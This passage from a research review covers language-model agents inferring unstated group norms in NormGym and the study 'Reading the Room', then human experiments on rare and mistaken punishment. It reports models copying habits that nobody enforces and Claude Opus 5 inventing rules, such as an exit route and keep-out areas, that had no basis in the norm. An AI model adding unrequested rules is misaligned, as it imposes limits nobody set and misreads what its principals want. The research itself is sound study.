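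In another experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star or using the word "side". Newcomers copied these habits, and those that followed the norm most often also copied the habits most often. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the editor wrote that every message must contain the lightning symbol, a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two editors designed to pay attention to sanctions copied the habits somewhat less.

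The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying these habits would use up much of the limit. Accuracy and norm-following fell in nearly every combination of editor and model. Both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the editing role. The falls were steepest for the models that had copied most before, so *Reading the Room* concludes that the models kept copying despite the word limit. This evidence is indirect, since a required symbol may also be harder to notice in the middle of a sonnet.

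Copying may be a normal way to join a group. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people also act by completing patterns, much as a language model does, by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. If so, the newcomers went wrong more by failing to use refusals to narrow down what they copied than by copying.

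### A habit shared by everyone in the café

Li and colleagues ran a similar test and got a more favourable result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept full joint success on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm. Its success fell on the other two, which each forbade a particular door. For one of them, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

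The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

- **Scoring.** *Reading the Room* counts every copied habit as an error. In NormGym, a model that paused after every move could still get full marks if it finished its errands within 100 steps.
- **The task.** When the habit was a shared door, the newcomer's errand already specified which door to use, so copying a different one would have meant failing the errand.
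- **The norms.** GPT-5.6 Sol faced only norms that it had already mastered, whereas the newcomers in the discussions often failed to follow the norm even without distracting habits.
- **The models.** GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the editors that copied, which included GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 8B.
- **The instructions.** The editor that did best had instructions to match the patterns in members' messages, so it was partly doing as it was told. This doesn't explain the copying by editors that had to identify a norm.

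NormGym's test is harder in one respect, because every other agent in the café shares the habit, so the newcomer can't see anyone go without it and escape a sanction. In the discussions, only one member had a given habit, and the other took part without it.

Strong models also add rules when nobody has planted a habit. Li and colleagues split each final guess into separate rules and found that 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's rules had no basis in the norm or the instructions. Another 29 per cent only repeated the instructions. In one queueing task, the model described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, because an imaginary rule lowers that score only if it interferes with an errand or leads to a real violation.

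### What faulty enforcement would probably do

A limited search found no 2026 test that drops, falsifies or delays sanctions for a language model that has to infer a norm. The appendices of the two studies don't contain one either. Ye and Steinhardt come closest on mistaken sanctions, but their agents could read the norms in their prompts.

NormGym does include a test without penalties, but for reinforcement-learning agents. One type of agent completed every errand in the café when neither violations nor collisions lowered its reward, and its joint success was 6.7 per cent. With both penalties, it completed only 10.7 per cent of its errands and spent over half of its steps waiting, while joint success rose to 8.0 per cent. It may therefore have learned to avoid acting more than it learned the norm.

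The designs and results of the two studies suggest how language models would cope with each fault, but nobody has tested these predictions.

**Rare sanctions** would probably hurt models that learn mainly from their own penalties. Suppose a model breaks the norm ten times before its guess about the norm settles, and needs three penalties to guess correctly. Its chance of receiving at least three would be 95 per cent at r = 0.5, but only 7 per cent at r = 0.1. Whether the harm is permanent depends on why guesses stop improving. If models settle after a certain time, rare enforcement would leave them with permanently worse guesses. If they settle after a certain number of penalties, it would only slow their learning.

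Watching others would matter more in this situation. If the other agents together break the norm nine times for each violation by the newcomer, a model that ignores the sanctions they receive has to wait ten times as long to see as many sanctions as a model that counts them. Ignoring their unpunished acts would do less harm than it does now, because a single unpunished act is weak evidence that the act is allowed when r is low.

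Memory could also become a problem. At r = 0.1 and f = 0.01, a calibrated learner needs about 32 violations, but a NormGym model remembers only ten steps in full. Unless violations were very frequent, 32 of them would be spread over far more steps than that. The model would then have to carry the evidence forward in its written guess and its confidence, and adjust that confidence slightly after each unpunished violation.

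Rare enforcement also makes it harder to find out whether a habit is required. In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer could leave out the star once and see whether the others still answered. If members refused only a tenth of the messages that broke a norm, the newcomer would have to leave out the star dozens of times to be fairly sure that it wasn't required. Copying every habit may then be sensible, as long as it takes little effort.

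**Mistaken sanctions** could mislead a model quickly, because its own penalties change its guess most. If 2 per cent of compliant steps received a cross, a model that complied for all 200 steps would receive about four crosses. The prompt describes every cross as a violation, so the model would have no reason to doubt them. Something similar happens by accident in *Reading the Room*. The editor that estimates members' beliefs checks whether every message from the newcomer breaks the proposed rule, even after the newcomer has started to comply. *Reading the Room* acknowledges that this assumption can be wrong, but doesn't measure the resulting harm.

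A NormGym model's memory of older penalties stores what the model was doing when each cross appeared. If a cross came more than ten steps after the offence, the model would have a record of some innocent act instead of the offence.

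## Human experiments with rare and mistaken punishment

Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond to rare and mistaken punishment, but nobody seems to have run similar tests on language models that have to infer a norm. In most of the human experiments, participants know the rule or the payoffs from the start, so the results show how people learn the punishment rate r and respond to it, not how they discover the rule.

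Similarly, drivers usually know the speed limit but have to learn from experience how strictly it is enforced. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) studied speed-camera records covering more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding dropped by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70 per cent. Higher fines had little additional effect. Most of these drivers probably already knew the limit, but the ticket showed them that it was enforced.

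### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in which 816 students and online participants had many chances to earn more by reporting a false result. Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* describes two stages. In the first, nobody checked the answers. In the second, the experimenters told participants that a random sample would be checked and that they would be fined for each false answer found. One group faced frequent checks and small fines, and the other faced rare checks and large fines. The expected fine was the same in both groups.

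Frequent small fines reduced cheating more, even when the experimenters announced the size of the fine in advance. The difference was larger among people who had cheated more in the first stage and when checks were rarer, and it disappeared when checks were moderately frequent. According to Technion Canada, if enforcement catches fewer than a tenth of violations, raising that share by a few percentage points drastically reduces violations.

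Teodorescu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier economic experiments whose results favoured severe punishment. Those experiments usually described the penalties and asked for a single decision, so participants could not learn from experience how often punishment came.

Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* used a game in which participants could take money from others, and a third party decided whether to punish them on uncertain evidence. The expected probability of punishment strongly influenced whether people took the money, but the size of the sanction didn't.

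Rare incentives can still work in some designs. *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a small chance of a large reward for honesty was effective when combined with punishments, while small rewards were ineffective or backfired.

### Why people discount rare punishments

When people choose from experience, they tend to act as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Psychologists call this *underweighting of rare events*. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, favour the explanation that people rely on a small sample of their past experiences, which often contains no rare outcomes.

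Suppose r = 0.05 and someone recalls ten violations. There is about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them was punished. The person would have to recall 59 violations for a 95 per cent chance that at least one was punished.

The next table compares rare and frequent punishments with the same expected cost. Each violation saves 1 unit of effort, and the expected punishment is always 1.5 units, so breaking the rule costs half a unit on average. The table shows how often breaking the rule would nevertheless seem worthwhile to someone who remembers only five or ten violations. (This table and the other calculations in this section that compare learners or errors are illustrations, not results from the papers.)

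| Punishment rate | Size of punishment | Seems worthwhile after 5 violations | Seems worthwhile after 10 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 19% | 17% |
| 1 | 1.5 | never | never |

This agrees with Technion Canada's claim about very low rates of enforcement. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the share of people who remember ten violations and no punishment from 60 to 35 per cent, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 barely changes that share, because nearly everyone already remembers a punishment.

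People often give a rare outcome too much weight when they read about it instead of experiencing it. Erev and Marx cite a classic study in which 83 per cent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. In another experiment, people chose between a certain 2 points and a gamble that paid 101 points 1 per cent of the time and 1 point otherwise. They chose the gamble 55 per cent of the time in the first five trials, which gave no feedback, but only 41 per cent of the time once they could see the outcomes, even though they had already read the odds.

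A newcomer told that littering carries a heavy fine may be careful at first, then less careful after littering a few times without being fined.

According to Technion Canada, people soon forget a rare, heavy punishment. But Erev and Marx describe a pattern that simple forgetting doesn't explain. In experiments with repeated choices, people were least likely to act on a rare outcome three trials after it happened, and most likely to do so 11 to 16 trials after it. Erev and Marx suggest that people learn from past moments that followed a similar sequence of events, and few such moments exist just after a rare loss. In their example, a person then has fewer than five to draw on, compared with about 44 when no loss is recent.

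In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) accept that people respond differently to described and experienced risks, but say that the causes and exact nature of the difference remain unclear.

Watching other people may not correct the tendency to underweight rare events. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) ran two preregistered experiments in which 312 people played a repeated game in groups. In the basic version, participants clearly preferred a reckless option with a rare danger. Plonsky and colleagues argue that behaviour spreads between people, which makes the problem worse. In a park where bystanders rarely shout at litterers, a newcomer mostly sees people litter without consequences.

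### Punishing the first offenders

Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, studied how an enforcer who can punish only some violations should use those punishments. The enforcer could spread them evenly over time or punish every early violation mildly. If people stop in response to the mild early punishments, the enforcer may never run out.

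In one experiment, 80 students in groups of four chose between two unmarked buttons 200 times. Nobody told them about a rule or the payoffs. The left button always paid 1 point. The right button, which stood for a violation, paid 3 points, or 0 if the computer punished the choice. In half the groups, the computer punished one violator in each round, and in the others it punished the first 200 violations.

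Participants chose the right-hand button, which counted as a violation, 67 per cent of the time when the computer spread punishments evenly and 8 per cent of the time when it punished every early violation. The evenly punished groups averaged 536 violations and more than 190 punishments. The other groups averaged 56 violations, all punished, so the computer never used up its 200 available punishments.

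Most people in the first condition probably learned that only the right button could be punished, but kept pressing it because it earned more. The computer punished about 36 per cent of their violations, so the right button earned about 1.9 points on average, nearly twice as much as the left. Each participant violated the rule about 134 times and received nearly 50 punishments. Since the left button never gave 0 points, a single punishment was enough to show that only the right button carried this risk.

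The experiment also can't show whether participants recognised a rule, because someone who avoids the right button may simply think that it pays badly.

Erev and colleagues used simulations to test when early punishment would fail. The simulated people based their choices partly on small samples of past outcomes. The researchers varied the probability of detecting a violation and raised the fine as detection became rarer, so that the expected fine stayed at 3 points. When the enforcer detected 90 per cent of violations, the violation rate was 80 per cent under even enforcement and 11 per cent under early punishment. At 30 per cent detection, the rates were 62 and 29 per cent. At 10 per cent, early punishment made little difference, with rates of 60 and 54 per cent. Letting the simulated people learn from others' outcomes made early punishment more effective only if detection was above about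 30 per cent.

They also tried the policy in the final exams of seven university courses. Each course used two rooms. In one room, proctors drew a seating map as soon as the exam began. In the other, they drew it 50 minutes later, which left them free early on to watch the students and discourage cheating with a look or a quiet warning.

After the exam, students rated how much cheating there had been compared with other exams. In all seven courses, the average rating was lower in the second room. This is only indirect evidence about punishment, because the researchers didn't measure how often the proctors intervened, and the students rated the cheating they perceived. The students also knew from the start that cheating was forbidden.

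### Noticing a punishment and acting on it

People may give rare punishments too little weight when they act but overestimate how common they are when asked. In *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Erev and Marx report both tendencies in a single experiment, in which people repeatedly chose between a certain loss and a risky option with a rare, larger loss. They chose as if the larger loss were less likely than it was, but overestimated its probability.

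This matters for norm identification because people can judge that a norm exists and still choose to break it. A person who litters after ten unpunished violations may still say that the park probably has a rule against littering.

It is unclear whether people also rely on small samples when they judge whether a rule exists. If they do, they will do much worse than a calibrated learner, which uses every violation it sees. At r = 0.1 and f = 0.01, someone who starts from even odds and uses only ten remembered violations would be 99 per cent sure of the norm only if at least three of them had been punished. That would happen 7 per cent of the time, however many violations they had seen.

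Asking people whether a rule exists can also affect their answer. Erev and Marx cite a study in which participants estimated the probability that a faulty fuel system was why a car wouldn't start. The average estimate rose from 15 to 23 per cent when the researchers listed specific fuel problems. Similarly, asking people whether the park forbids littering might make them more inclined to think it does, whatever they had seen. An experimenter could reduce this problem by asking the same question about acts that nobody punishes.

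### Working out what brings punishment

A 2025 experiment comes closer to testing whether people can discover which acts lead to punishment. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment*, 267 people first had to learn about punishments from experience, and the experimenters later explained how the punishments worked. Before this explanation, people who faced mild, frequent punishment avoided it more than people who faced severe, infrequent punishment.

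The frequency of punishment accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in avoidance. Frequent punishment made people more likely to fall into a group the researchers called sensitive, and rare punishment into one they called compulsive. Frequency had no further detectable effect once the analysis took these groups into account, so a single average learning rate would describe people badly.

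This result supports Teodorescu and colleagues' finding in a different task, but participants still had to learn only about consequences for themselves. None of the experiments described here required people to infer a group's unstated rule by watching others be sanctioned for only some of their violations.

### Punishing on unreliable information

Many experiments on mistaken punishment use a *public goods game*. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each member earns more by *free riding*, which means keeping their own money and still sharing what others put in. In some versions, members can also pay to reduce one another's earnings.

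Participants in public goods games know the rules, and most can probably guess that others want them to contribute. When everyone can see who contributed, the option to punish usually improves cooperation. However, Sousa (2010) found that punishment couldn't promote cooperation in one such game if enforcement was unlikely.

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) gave players unreliable information about others' contributions. Players remained very willing to punish, so more of the punishment fell on people who didn't deserve it, and the option to punish was less effective at promoting cooperation than it is with accurate information. In Baumann and Friehe's game, outsiders showed more restraint and considered the quality of the evidence when deciding whether to punish.

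Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied how severely players could punish each other over a long series of rounds. When players had accurate information, more severe punishment increased contributions and average earnings, even after subtracting the cost of punishment. When information was inaccurate, the ordinary level of punishment left players worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. Very severe punishment increased cooperation, but after subtracting its cost, players earned about as much as they would have without punishment.

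As in the park, mistakes make up a larger share of punishments when more people comply, but they needn't prevent an onlooker from learning the norm. An onlooker who sees the same faulty record will see players punish only apparent free riders, so the norm will look clear and the enforcement accurate. But a contributor who was punished by mistake knows that they contributed, and may conclude either that the group doesn't value contributions or that contributing won't protect them.

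Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, found that giving one person all the power to punish stopped perverse punishment (punishing cooperative members) but didn't increase cooperation.

Some groups deliberately punish innocent members by penalising everyone for one person's offence. *A slap on the wrist, for whom?* (Peer Community in Registered Reports, 2025) describes an experiment in which people in groups of three could underreport their group's income to pay less tax. The researchers set the probability of punishment at either 0 or 30 per cent, and compared penalties for individuals with penalties for the whole group. *Punishing the whole group not just the individual* (Aarhus University) reports that the risk of punishment reduced cheating, and that group penalties worked better than individual ones. People who know the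 rule may behave better when others would suffer for their offence. But group penalties would make the rule harder for a newcomer to identify, because people who followed it would be punished too.

Results from any one public goods game may not generalise. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) describes 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants in total. The effect of punishment ranged from a 43 per cent improvement in welfare to a 44 per cent reduction, depending on the version. It depended most on whether players could communicate, and also on how much they could see of the outcomes.

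### Punishing the innocent and missing the guilty

Experiments disagree about whether mistaken punishment or missed violations do more harm. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports two experiments in which people decided whether to steal from others. The experiments varied the probabilities of punishing someone who hadn't stolen and of letting a thief go free. Both errors weakened deterrence, but punishing the innocent weakened it more.

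In *Judicial error and cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran ran a public goods game in which an authority was meant to punish free riders. The authority sometimes punished people who had contributed everything and sometimes let free riders escape. Both errors reduced cooperation, and their effects were symmetric.

In the simplest economic model, breaking a rule raises a person's chance of punishment by r − f, where r is the chance that a violator is punished and f is the chance that an innocent person is punished. Lowering r by one percentage point therefore weakens the incentive to comply exactly as much as raising f by one point. Mistaken punishment weakens the incentive because people who might be punished anyway have less to lose by breaking the rule.

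Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the asymmetry in their results entirely to differences in the expected utility of stealing, not to any special dislike of injustice. Expected utility can produce this asymmetry if money matters more to people who have less of it. Suppose utility is the square root of money, and someone with 100 units could steal 20 more and faces a fine of 50. The fine reduces an innocent person's utility by 2.93 and a thief's by 2.59, because the thief still has the stolen money. A one-point rise in f, the chance of fining an innocent person, would then weaken deterrence about 13 per cent more than a one-point fall in r, the chance of fining a thief. The two studies also used different games, so they don't directly contradict each other.

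When participants in the public goods game could choose which error to prevent, they preferred to let free riders escape rather than punish contributors. Markussen and colleagues found that this preference was as strong as they would expect from people trying to maximise their income, and they saw no sign of an additional concern for fairness.

For a newcomer who doesn't know the rule, the two errors can have very different effects even if they equally weaken the incentive to comply. At r = 0.1, raising f from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the number of violations a calibrated learner needs from about 32 to about 220, as calculated earlier. Lowering r to 0.06 while keeping f at 0.01 reduces r − f by the same amount, but increases the number only to about 78. The experiments on judicial error couldn't detect this difference, because they measured whether people stole or contributed, not whether they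 could work out an unknown rule.
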